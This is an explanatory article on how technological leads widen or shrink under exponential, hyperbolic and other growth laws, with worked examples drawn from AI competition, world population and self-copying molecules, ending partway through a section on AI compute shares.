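# Exponential and superexponential growth: when technological leads widen or shrink

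## What is a technological lead, and what kinds of growth are there?

A technological lead is one competitor's advantage over another in the level of some technology, such as the efficiency of its AI software or the output of its factories. The competitors may be companies, countries or blocs of countries. The one ahead is the leader and the other is the follower. A lead can grow, stay the same or vanish while both keep improving, as they usually do. The subject has drawn new attention because AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, which could change how fast both competitors improve.

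People often state a lead in AI as a length of time, for example by saying that a follower is six months behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible future gap at up to nine months. How much better the leader's technology is depends on how much it improved in those months. Epoch AI measures this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. It reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer), while models without this ability have gained 6 points a year. A six-month lead is therefore about 7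 points on the faster trend and about 3 on the slower one.

The ambiguity affects policy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows, which treats the lead as an amount of time. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them seemed to have a clear answer.

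### Three measures of a lead

There are at least three reasonable ways to measure the distance between two competitors. The capability ratio is the leader's level divided by the follower's level at the same moment. The absolute gap is the leader's level minus the follower's. The time lag is the time between the leader reaching a given level and the follower reaching it. Unlike miles and kilometres, which are units for one quantity, these measures can move in different directions.

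| What happens | Levels at the start (leader, follower) | Levels at the end | Capability ratio | Absolute gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both add 20 a year, for five years | 100, 90 | 200, 190 | 1.11 → 1.05 | 10 → 10 | 6 → 6 months |
| Both double every year, for one year | 100, 71 | 200, 141 | 1.41 → 1.41 | 29 → 59 | 6 → 6 months |
| Both speed up, the leader slightly more, for one year | 100, 71 | 400, 250 | 1.41 → 1.60 | 29 → 150 | 6 → 4 months |

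In the bottom row, the leader's doubling time falls from twelve months to six at the start of the year. The follower also speeds up, though not quite as much. At the end of the year the leader is ahead by a larger ratio and a much larger absolute amount, yet the follower is only four months behind, because the leader passed the follower's level of 250 just four months earlier. The follower is therefore catching up when the lead is measured as a time lag and falling behind when it is measured as a ratio, and both measurements are correct.

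Real measurements disagree in the same way. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence found that the top Chinese models trailed on benchmark scores by 15 per cent early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent after a DeepSeek release in September. By this measure the lead seems close to vanishing, which is hard to reconcile with a lag of several months. The scale may be part of the explanation. On LiveBench, the test behind the last comparison, DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. DeepSeek therefore missed 18.9 points, about 14 per cent more than the 16.6 that Anthropic's model missed. Scores with a maximum of 100 also converge as competitors approach the top, whatever happens to the underlying technology.

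Even a scale with no maximum can mislead. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings (the standard measure of playing strength) have risen roughly in a straight line. The Elo rating is a logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and those odds have grown exponentially. The same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other, so "twice as good at chess" has no meaning until someone picks a scale. Similarly, the frontier on Epoch's index rises by a steady number of points, but that doesn't mean a model with 150 points is 20 per cent better than one with 125.

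A trend line is also an unreliable way to convert between points and months. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, a four-month lag would be less than 5 points. The frontier advances in jumps with each release, which probably explains some of the difference.

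For the mathematics to apply, doubling the level, written A, must have a definite meaning. It does for the output of an economy and for the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when the same work takes half the computing power. On present understanding, doubling general intelligence has no definite meaning.

### Growth rate, doubling time and growth exponent

The growth rate g is the level's rate of increase divided by the level itself, g = (dA/dt)/A. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by g, or about 0.69/g. A level with a growth rate of 0.69 a year doubles every year, and one with a growth rate of 0.07 a year doubles about every ten years.

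The growth rate also links two measures of a lead, the capability ratio and the time lag. The logarithm of the ratio equals the lag multiplied by the leader's average growth rate over that lag, so the same lag means a larger ratio when growth is faster. With a lag of six months and a leader whose capability doubles every year, the ratio is 1.41. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a doubling time of about three months for effective training compute, which combines the computing power used for training with gains in software efficiency. At that pace, six months contain two doublings and the ratio is 4. With monthly doubling, the same lag would give a ratio of 64.

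To ask whether growth speeds up, one needs a rule that connects the pace of improvement to the level already reached. The usual choice is

dA/dt = kA^p

where k is a constant that sets the overall speed and p is the growth exponent. (Ord writes this exponent as r, a letter that other writers on AI use for the returns to research, which is a different quantity.) Dividing both sides by A gives g = kA^(p−1), and this form shows what the exponent does. When p is below 1, the growth rate falls as the level rises. When p equals 1, the level drops out of the formula and the growth rate is constant, which is exponential growth. When p is above 1, the growth rate rises with the level.

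| Growth exponent | Shape on an ordinary graph | Shape on a logarithmic graph | Successive doublings, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | Curves upward gently, as the square of time | Bends over and keeps flattening | 12, 17, 24, 34 months |
| p = 1 | Curves upward ever more steeply | Straight line | 12, 12, 12, 12 months |
| p = 2 | Stays low, then shoots up towards a vertical line | Bends upward towards the same vertical line | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months |

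Growth is superexponential when the growth rate rises as the level rises. In the bottom row of the table, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the endless series of doublings takes only 24 months in total (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on). Taken literally, this means the level passes every finite value before the 24 months are up. Superexponential growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called hyperbolic growth.

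Under this equation, every exponent above 1, even 1.001, produces hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, and many discussions treat "superexponential" and "hyperbolic" as synonyms. Ord shows that under other equations growth can be superexponential without being hyperbolic. If dA/dt equals A multiplied by the logarithm of A, the level grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. He also imagines an AI system that improves by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after that. Its growth is superexponential because the rate keeps rising, but if the pattern simply continued, the level would never become infinite.

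Economists call p = 1 a knife-edge because a small change in p in either direction eventually leads to a very different future, though not quickly. With p = 1.05 each doubling takes about 3.5 per cent less time than the one before, and with p = 0.95 about 3.5 per cent more. Over the two or three doublings that a researcher might observe, noise could easily hide the difference. Ord likewise concludes that near p = 1, rough measurements of AI capability will be of very little help in predicting which path lies ahead.

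### Hyperbolas and infinity

The best-known hyperbola in social science describes world population. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted the curve to 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7 per cent. They reasoned that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population gets better at surviving and its growth rate rises with its size. The curve goes to infinity near the end of 2026, and *Doomsday* gave the date as Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday.

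Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, reexamined the population record with newer data and found several growth regimes where the 1960 paper had found one. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE the population grew exponentially, tripling about every three thousand years. Growth then became superexponential. From 1700 to 2000 the population followed a steep hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030, but after 2000 it fell below that curve. The 1960 formula gives roughly 50 billion people for 2023, when the actual population was about 8 billion.

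The hyperbola was still useful. For three centuries it described population better than an exponential could have, and it captured the way growth was feeding on itself. Ord defends its use for AI in the same way. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and he compares the hyperbola to the exponential curve that fits the early part of an S-shaped process before crowding or scarcity flattens it. The date at which the curve reaches infinity is then a time by which the model must have failed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more cautious and calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

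A lead depends more on how much growth happens before the curve fails than on where the curve would end. A hyperbola may hold for only a short time and still span an enormous range of levels, because so much of its growth comes late. Forethought roughly estimates, with a very wide margin of error, that AI software could become about a trillion times more efficient, or some forty doublings, before it met physical limits.

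### Why AI raises the question

In most industries the product does not carry out the research. A faster car, for example, does not design the next car. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that computer chips are a partial exception, because better chips run better tools for designing chips. In their view, AI may differ in how much of the research the product could take over. If AI systems did all of it, each improvement would enlarge and speed up the workforce that looks for the next one, so A would appear on both sides of the growth equation.

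The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff worked out a simple version in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose that computing speed doubles in two years and that AI systems do all the research behind the doubling. After the first doubling, these systems run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues, the speed becomes infinite four years after the start. This is the p = 2 case again, and it leaves out the fact that research problems get harder and new chips take time to build.

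Automating AI research means having AI systems, rather than people, do the tasks that produce better AI, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. The automation can be partial. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of its approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The same figures put the share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision at 1 per cent in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August 2026.

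A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Software here includes algorithms, training data and methods of using a finished model. Forethought expects this feedback loop to start before any loop that runs through chips, because the work is entirely digital and training a new model takes about three months, whereas building a chip factory takes years. Even with automated research, progress keeps accelerating only if doubling the research input more than doubles the output, and estimates of that return vary widely.

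### Three candidate answers

Such growth might leave a lead unchanged, with the follower staying the same distance behind. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article about a Chinese model, expresses surprise that American companies are not widening their lead in capabilities despite having far more resources.

Another answer is that leads shrink, because a follower can copy what the leader had to discover. Chan and colleagues mention the spread of technology as one thing that could keep any single actor from becoming too powerful.

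Leads could instead widen, because the competitor with the better AI systems would also have the better researchers. Ord expects AI-driven research to increase the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one.

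## When do two equal competitors draw apart, and when do they draw level?

In the basic case, two competitors improve the same technology without copying each other, trading with each other or drawing on shared resources. Both follow the same growth equation with the same constants, but one starts at a higher level. Any change in the lead must then come from the form of that equation, so it makes sense to solve this case before adding unequal resources or copying.

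### The ratio rule

Let L be the leader's level, F the follower's level and R the capability ratio L/F. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference:

ln R = ln L − ln F

The logarithm of a level rises at that level's growth rate, because d(ln A)/dt is the same thing as (dA/dt)/A. Therefore

d(ln R)/dt = g(L) − g(F)

If the leader grows at a continuous rate of 55 per cent a year and the follower at 50 per cent, the ratio of leader to follower rises at 5 per cent a year. This holds whatever is growing. Biologists use the same rule for competing populations, and Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, treat a population's growth rate at a given moment as the true measure of its fitness then, because that rate alone determines which population is gaining on the other.

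Between equal competitors, only the level can make the growth rates differ. The leader has the higher level, so the ratio widens exactly when the growth rate rises with the level. For the equation dA/dt = kA^p, the growth rate is kA^(p−1), and the rule becomes

d(ln R)/dt = k(L^(p−1) − F^(p−1))

This is positive when p is above 1, so the competitors draw apart, and negative when p is below 1, so they draw level. It is zero when p equals 1, which is exponential growth.

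The absolute gap, L − F, grows whenever p is above 0, because its rate of change, kL^p − kF^p, is then positive. When p is between 0 and 1, the absolute gap therefore grows while the ratio L/F shrinks towards 1.

Whether a lead is widening is easier to determine than whether growth will explode. Ord shows that unless we assume a fixed exponent, no measurement over a limited range of levels can settle whether growth will reach infinity, because stronger growth at one level can offset weak growth at another. To apply the ratio rule today, we only need to compare the growth rates at the leader's and the follower's present levels.

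### Why the time lag stays the same

The time lag behaves more simply than the ratio. Write the growth equation in its general form, dA/dt = f(A), where f gives the speed of improvement at each level. Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the steps gives the time needed to climb from one level to another, as Ord does:

time from level a to level b = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from a to b

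Neither the date nor the competitor's identity appears in this formula. Let τ be the time the follower takes to climb from its own starting level to the leader's starting level. From then on, the follower follows the same growth path as the leader, because it starts from the same level and obeys the same equation. It therefore reaches every later level exactly τ after the leader did. This holds for slow, exponential and hyperbolic growth, provided that f stays above zero so that growth never stalls.

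The capability ratio can therefore grow very large while the lag stays the same. The ratio depends on both the lag and the growth rate, so if the lag is fixed, the ratio changes only with the growth rate. A follower who is ten weeks behind stays ten weeks behind, but as growth speeds up, the leader improves more in ten weeks.

The proof assumes that the speed of improvement depends on the capability level, not on the date. Suppose instead that two competitors with a capability ratio of 1.1 are both growing exponentially at a rate of 0.5 a year when better chips go on sale and double both growth rates at once. The ratio stays at 1.1 because the growth rates are still equal. But the lag falls from 70 days to 35, because the follower covers the gap in half the time the leader took.

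The effect of acceleration on a lead therefore depends on its cause. If growth speeds up because the level has risen, the lag stays constant and the ratio widens. If exponential growth speeds up because of something outside the race that helps both sides equally, the ratio stays constant and the lag shrinks. A graph of the leader's progress looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a comparison with the follower. The two effects can also combine, as in the earlier example where both sides sped up, the leader slightly more, and the ratio rose while the lag fell. That could not happen if each competitor's pace depended only on its own level.

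### Three races with the same start

Let k be 0.5, measure time in years, and start the leader at 1.1 and the follower at 1.0. The growth equation then has these solutions, where A₀ is the starting level:

- p = 1/2: A(t) = (√A₀ + t/4)²
- p = 1: A(t) = A₀e^(t/2)
- p = 2: A(t) = A₀/(1 − A₀t/2)

Each cell of the table gives the leader's level, the follower's level and the capability ratio.

| Year | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
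|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10, 1.00; ratio 1.10 | 1.10, 1.00; ratio 1.10 | 1.10, 1.00; ratio 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.69, 1.56; ratio 1.08 | 1.81, 1.65; ratio 1.10 | 2.44, 2.00; ratio 1.22 |
| 1.7 | 2.17, 2.03; ratio 1.07 | 2.57, 2.34; ratio 1.10 | 16.9, 6.7; ratio 2.5 |
| 1.8 | 2.25, 2.10; ratio 1.07 | 2.71, 2.46; ratio 1.10 | 110, 10; ratio 11 |
| 10 | 12.59, 12.25; ratio 1.03 | 163, 148; ratio 1.10 | Both curves have gone vertical |
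| Time lag throughout | 71 days | 70 days | 66 days |

At p = 1/2, the follower closes most of the proportional gap, and by year 10 the leader is only 3 per cent ahead, although the absolute gap has grown from 0.10 to 0.34. At p = 1, the ratio between them stays constant while the absolute gap grows from 0.10 to about 15.

At p = 2, the lead widens slowly at first. The leader starts with a growth rate of 0.55 a year and the follower with 0.50, and after a full year the ratio of leader to follower has only risen from 1.10 to 1.22. Both curves still look ordinary at that point, although more than half of the time to the singularity has passed. Most of the widening comes in the last few weeks before the singularity. At year 1.8, the leader's growth rate is 55 a year and the follower's is 5.

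The leader's curve goes vertical at year 1.82 and the follower's at year 2.00, the same 66-day lag as at the start.

### The quantity that does not change

In each regime, one measure of the lead stays fixed. To find it, differentiate A^(1−p) with respect to time:

d(A^(1−p))/dt = (1 − p)A^(−p) × kA^p = (1 − p)k

The level cancels, so A^(1−p) changes at the same steady rate for the leader and the follower. The difference between them,

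L^(1−p) − F^(1−p),

therefore never changes. At p = 0 this is the ordinary absolute gap. At p = 1/2 it is the difference between the square roots of the levels, and at p = 2 it is the difference between their reciprocals. At p = 1 the expression is always zero and says nothing, but the logarithm of the ratio takes its place. Dividing the conserved difference by (1 − p)k gives the time lag, so in a sense it is the constant lag again, written in terms of levels.

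The same algebra appears in the study of self-copying molecules. Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, solve the growth equation for any exponent. In their solution, A^(1−p) equals its starting value plus a term proportional to time.

We can use the conserved quantity to find the follower's level when the leader reaches its singularity. At p = 2, the reciprocals of the starting levels are 0.909 and 1, and the difference between them stays at 0.091. At the singularity the leader's level goes to infinity and its reciprocal to zero, so the follower's reciprocal must be 0.091 and its level must be 11. The lag gives the same number, because the follower is always where the leader was 66 days earlier, and the leader's level was 11 at 66 days before its singularity.

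A bigger initial lead leaves the follower at a lower level when the leader's output becomes infinite. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the p = 2 equation to national economies, at first ignoring trade and the spread of technology. It takes American output to be about eight times British output and notes that this ratio would never change if both economies grew exponentially at the same rate. Under hyperbolic growth, the larger economy grows faster and takes an ever larger share of the total. With starting levels of 8 and 1, the conserved difference between the reciprocals is 7/8, so British output would have risen by only 14 per cent when American output became infinite. I would not read this as a forecast, but it shows how strongly the result at p = 2 depends on assuming that the economies are isolated.

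Another use of the conserved quantity is to remove time from the problem. If M is the multiple by which the leader's level has grown since the start, and R₀ is the starting ratio, then

R^(p−1) = 1 + (R₀^(p−1) − 1) × M^(p−1)

At p = 2 this reduces to R − 1 = (R₀ − 1) × M. A leader who starts 10 per cent ahead and improves a hundredfold ends with a ratio of 11, as in the table. The speed constant k has dropped out. Even if k varied from year to year, as long as it varied equally for both competitors, the ratio would still depend only on how much the leader had improved.

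When the exponent p is just above 1, a lead can widen only slightly even over a large improvement. At p = 1.1, a leader who starts 10 per cent ahead is 16 per cent ahead after improving a hundredfold, although the curve still has a singularity.

### Widening without a singularity

Under the equation dA/dt = kA^p, a lead widens only when growth is heading for infinity. Ord's A log A equation separates the two. With a speed constant added, it reads

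dA/dt = kA log A

where the logarithm is the natural one. The growth rate is k log A, which rises with the level, so the ratio rule says that the lead must widen. Ord's test for a singularity is what he calls the blow-up condition: the integral of 1/f(A), from the starting level to infinity, must be finite. That integral is the time needed to climb to infinity. For A^p it is finite whenever p is above 1. For A log A it grows without limit, though extremely slowly, which is why the level stays finite.

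Ord's solution for k = 1 is A(t) = A₀^(e^t). The exponent itself grows exponentially, which he calls doubly exponential growth. The ratio between two such competitors follows the same pattern, R(t) = R₀^(e^t), so it eventually exceeds any finite value.

The worked example needs new starting levels because the logarithm of 1 is zero, so a follower at 1.0 would never improve, and one below 1 would get worse. Ord's positivity condition excludes such cases by requiring the speed of improvement to be above zero at every level from the start upwards. Starting levels of 2.2 and 2.0 keep the initial ratio at 1.1. With k still at 0.5, the ratio reaches 1.3 at year 2, 2.0 at year 4, 6.8 at year 6 and about 180 at year 8. The follower is 94 days behind the whole time.

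The leader has to improve much more to gain this advantage than it does at p = 2. By year 6 its level is about 7.5 million, against 1.1 million for the follower. After a hundredfold improvement the ratio is 1.9, compared with 11 at p = 2. The lead therefore widens without limit only over the very long run, and A log A growth may reach some physical limit while the ratio is still modest.

Ord suggests that this equation could arise, for example, if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. He reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had preferred the same equation in 2003, partly because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world. Ord admits that the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow in equations of this kind, and that a modest tendency for ideas to get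 harder to find would push growth out of it. He thinks the zone becomes much wider once a model includes the time each round of research takes.

A singularity does make one difference to a lead, which is that the ratio between the competitors widens even on a logarithmic scale. In the A log A race, the logarithm of the leader's level is always 1.14 times the logarithm of the follower's, so the ratio is constant on that scale. At p = 2, the leader's level becomes infinite while the follower's is still finite, so the ratio becomes infinite on the logarithmic scale and on any other scale that rises without limit as A does. The time lag is the same on every scale that keeps the levels in order.

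Real growth rates may also stop rising. Suppose the growth rate climbs with the level until it is ten times its original value, then stays there. The time lag between the competitors doesn't change, so the logarithm of their ratio ends up ten times as large. An initial ratio of 1.1 becomes 1.1 to the tenth power, or 2.6, and remains there. The ratio can widen without limit only if the growth rate rises without limit.

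A ceiling on the level has a larger effect. In the p = 2 race, multiplying the speed of improvement by (1 − A/1,000) makes progress stop as the level approaches 1,000. The early race is almost identical to the one in the table. The ratio peaks at about 82, when the leader has reached 988 and the follower 12. The follower reaches 988 66 days later, and the ratio is back to about 1.01. If both competitors face the same ceiling and nobody interferes, even an enormous lead lasts only about as long as the original time lag. We can't tell from the growth equation whether the leader could do something irreversible in those 66 days.

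### The same pattern among copying molecules

Chemists who study the origin of life have for decades applied this equation to replicators, molecules that serve as templates for copies of themselves. Some of their systems run in a test tube. A replicator's concentration corresponds to the level A, and its growth exponent depends on the chemistry of copying. Karev and Koonin, following a classification by the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith, describe three outcomes: "survival of everybody" when the exponent is below 1, survival of the fittest when it equals 1, and "survival of the common" when it is above 1.

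A 1986 experiment produced growth with p below 1. The chemist Günter von Kiedrowski made a short strand of DNA-like material, six units long, that copied itself by holding two three-unit pieces side by side until they joined. The new strand then tended to stay stuck to its template, and a stuck pair cannot copy anything. At high concentrations nearly all the strands are in pairs, and the number of free strands rises only as the square root of the total. Four times as much material therefore produces copies only twice as fast. Chemists call this growth, with p = 1/2, parabolic. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1997), in *From Replicators to Reproducers*, argue that the first molecules to copy themselves from a template would also have grown more slowly than exponentially.

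Such molecules usually compete in a reactor with a steady outflow that removes the same fraction of every type. The outflow lowers all growth rates equally and cancels out of the ratio rule, so the results for free growth still hold. Unlike equal competitors, replicators also differ in how fast they copy, which makes the exponent's influence easier to see.

Under parabolic growth, a faster copier gains share until its own abundance slows it down, and then the shares settle. In Karev and Koonin's solution, the final shares are proportional to the squares of the copying rates when p = 1/2. A type that copies 10 per cent faster therefore ends up 21 per cent more common than the slower type, which survives. Two types with the same copying rate end up equally common regardless of how they started.

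Under exponential growth, the ratio between the two types changes at a constant rate equal to the difference between their copying rates. The faster type eventually takes over however rare it was at the start, and a head start for the slower type only delays this.

Hyperbolic growth arises when copying needs two molecules of the same kind, or a helper whose numbers rise along with the template's. A virus can work like this in an infected cell. Its RNA carries the instructions for an enzyme that copies only that virus's RNA, so more RNA means both more templates and more enzyme. The biophysicist Manfred Eigen told Web of Stories that his group measured this growth and could rule out an exponential curve. He recalled that the amount of virus rose very slowly at first and then seemed almost to go to infinity. *Early Replicons* (Schuster and Stadler, 2007) also cites the early phase of a viral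 infection in bacteria as an example of the long delay and steep rise that the equation predicts.

The general version of this mechanism is the hypercycle, a ring of replicators in which each helps to copy the next. Eigen and Schuster developed its theory in *The Hypercycle* (1978). Schuster and Stadler show that in the simplest hyperbolic model, where each type helps only itself, any type can win, depending on the starting concentrations. A faster copier wins from a wider range of starting concentrations, but not from all of them.

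Under hyperbolic growth, a head start can outweigh a faster growth rate. Piñero and Solé (2018), in *Nonequilibrium Entropic Bounds for Darwinian Replicators*, note that hyperbolic growth with rate constant h and starting concentration x₀ reaches infinity at time 1/(h × x₀). The competitor with the larger h × x₀ therefore gets there first. A newcomer that copies 10 per cent faster must begin with at least 91 per cent of the incumbent's concentration to win, but a new mutant begins as a single molecule. According to the survey article *Hypercycle*, an established hypercycle is very unlikely to be replaced, even by a more efficient one. The article connects this once-for-ever selection with life's single genetic code.

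The losing molecule disappears because the outflow removes it faster than it can copy itself. By contrast, a company or country that falls behind the leader in relative terms usually keeps improving in absolute terms, and in isolation it would reach the leader's present level after a time equal to its current lag. Under hyperbolic growth, one competitor's head start drives the other to extinction only when they also compete for shares of a fixed total.

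### When drawing level fails

Schuster and Stadler object that the pure parabolic equation makes extinction impossible. At p = 1/2 the growth rate is k/√A, which rises without limit as the level A falls towards zero, so even the worst replicator recovers once it is rare enough. In real chemistry, rare strands seldom meet a partner, so they stay single and grow exponentially at a finite rate. If that rate is below the outflow rate, the type dies out.

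In *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026) modelled the pairing and separation of strands directly and found limits on how many types can coexist. Chance also affects coexistence. Most types survive in the simulations in *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* when the population is large and the copying rates are similar, which suggests that coexistence is less secure when the population is small or the rates differ widely.

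Meszéna and Szathmáry point out that rarity helps a replicator only if its growth slows in response to its own numbers. If strands of different types stick to each other as readily as to their own kind, both types slow down according to their total number. The rare type then has no advantage, and the faster copier drives out the slower one. Two equal copiers would keep their starting ratio, even though both grew parabolically.

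In technology, whether slow growth brings competitors level depends on whether each works through its own supply of easy ideas. The p = 1/2 race assumes that each does, so the follower improves faster because it can still make easy discoveries that the leader has already used up. If improvement becomes harder for both as soon as the leader advances, for example because they depend on the same dwindling supply of training data, slow growth no longer brings them level.

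Kovács and colleagues also studied competitors with different exponents by adding one exponential replicator to a community of sub-exponential ones. Once the exponential replicator was established, only its concentration changed when the total increased. It could become far more common than its rivals even if its copying rate was lower, and in a changing environment random fluctuations could then eliminate the rivals one by one.

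## What if one competitor has more resources or automates its research first?

So far, the two competitors have differed only in their starting levels. Real competitors may also differ in how many chips they have, how fast their resources grow, or how early they automate their research with AI systems. Any of these differences can widen a lead even if growth doesn't accelerate, and some can reverse the lead. As before, the competitors do not copy each other.

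### Unequal growth rates

Suppose both competitors grow exponentially, the leader at a continuous rate g₁ and the follower at g₂. By the ratio rule, the logarithm of the capability ratio rises by g₁ − g₂ each year, so after t years

R(t) = R₀ × exp((g₁ − g₂)t)

Both curves are straight lines on a logarithmic graph, but if g₁ is larger, the ratio between them grows without limit. If two competitors start level and their continuous growth rates differ by 0.23 a year (ln 100 divided by 20), the ratio grows by about 26 per cent a year and reaches 100 after 20 years.

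Comparing annual percentages can make a lead seem to widen faster than it does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth of OpenAI's computing power at around fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. Those growth rates, 300 and 200 per cent, are 100 percentage points apart, but OpenAI gains only about a third on the world each year, because 4 divided by 3 is 1.33. In a deliberately naive example from Epoch AI, two companies start with a fifth of the world's AI computing power and grow at OpenAI's pace. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. Soon after that, their growth would have to slow to the rate at which the world makes chips.

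Unequal growth rates also lengthen the time lag, which stays constant when competitors grow at the same rate. If the leader grows at 0.73 a year and the follower at 0.50, and they start level, after 20 years the follower is where the leader was 6.3 years earlier.

One competitor can keep growing faster than another only if the cause of its faster growth persists. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies and finds persistent causes that don't require AI to improve itself. Wide use of AI generates data that helps improve it, and the income pays for more hardware. In this model, an intelligence explosion is sufficient for lasting dominance but not necessary. In many of the simulations, though, the lead shrinks because technology spreads and capital adjusts slowly.

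### Unequal computing power

A fixed advantage in computing power has a less obvious effect, because it depends on how quickly research gets harder. Ord adapts an equation from the economics of growth to the case where AI systems do all the research:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

A is software efficiency, C is the computing power used for research, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. The exponent of A includes λ because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

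The growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. The returns to software research, r, are λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. When r is below 1, p is also below 1.

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δC^λ A^(λ−β), which falls as the level rises if r is below 1. Start two competitors level and give one of them twice the computing power. It grows faster and moves ahead, but the further ahead it gets, the harder its remaining ideas are to find, and its growth rate falls towards the follower's. The growth rates are equal when C₁^λ A₁^(λ−β) = C₂^λ A₂^(λ−β), and solving for the ratio gives

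A₁/A₂ = (C₁/C₂)^(λ/(β−λ)) = (C₁/C₂)^(r/(1−r))

The ratio tends to this value wherever the two competitors start. Diminishing returns therefore bring competitors level only if they have equal computing power. A leader with twice the computing power ends up with software 2 times as efficient as its competitor's at r = 0.5, 16 times at r = 0.8 and 512 times at r = 0.9. The final shares of the parabolic replicators followed the same rule.

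The table shows the capability ratio over time when the leader has twice the follower's computing power. Both start level, their computing power stays fixed, λ is 1, and the follower's software initially grows at a rate of one doubling a year.

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 4.6 | 32 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 7.1 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1.93 | 10 | About 1 million |
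| 100 | 1.99 | 14 | About 10³⁰ |
| Limit | 2 | 16 | None |

At r = 1, the two competitors again grow exponentially at unequal rates. At r = 0.8, the ratio approaches a limit of 16 but is still short of it after a century. A smaller λ slows the approach further. Lowering λ to 0.5 at r = 0.8 reduces the ratio after ten years from 7.1 to 4.1 but leaves the limit unchanged.

In reality, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If both competitors tripled their computing power every year, the ratio at r = 0.8 would reach 15 in just under five years. That would still take the same amount of software progress, because for a given λ and r the ratio depends only on how much the follower's software has improved. With λ = 1 and r = 0.8, the ratio is 4.3 after a tenfold improvement, 8 after a hundredfold and 15 after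 a millionfold. A millionfold improvement is about twenty doublings, half the number Forethought guessed might be physically possible.

### When more computing power beats a head start

Above r = 1, growth speeds up as the level rises, so a head start helps the leader while extra computing power helps the follower. To see which matters more, write k for δC^λ and number the leader 1 and the follower 2. The follower gains on the leader when its growth rate is higher:

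k₂A₂^(p−1) > k₁A₁^(p−1)

If the inequality is true now, it stays true, because every gain in the follower's relative level also raises its relative growth rate. The follower must also overtake before either competitor reaches its singularity, where its growth curve goes vertical. A competitor growing at rate g reaches that point after a time of 1/((p−1)g), so the one growing faster today gets there first. If the inequality is false, the follower keeps falling further behind.

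Put in terms of computing power, the follower overtakes when

C₂/C₁ > (A₁/A₂)^((r−1)/r)

Suppose the leader's software is four times as efficient and r is 1.2. The right-hand side is then 4 to the power of one sixth, or 1.26. A follower with 20 per cent more computing power loses, and one with 30 per cent more eventually wins. If the follower has twice the computing power, λ is 1, and the leader's software initially grows at a continuous rate of 0.63 a year, the follower overtakes the leader after about two and a half years.

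A head start in software matters more when returns are higher. A competitor with twice the computing power can overcome a rival's software lead of up to 64 times at r = 1.2, but only 4 times at r = 2 and 2.8 times at r = 3. When r is only slightly above 1, growth still approaches a singularity, but the competitor with more chips will usually reach it first.

### How AI computing power is divided

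The best company figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover the computing power that each developer uses, whether it owns the chips or rents them. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform divided by the figure for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). The last column below applies the compute-ratio formula at r = 0.8. At r = 0.5, the limit is the ratio of computing power.

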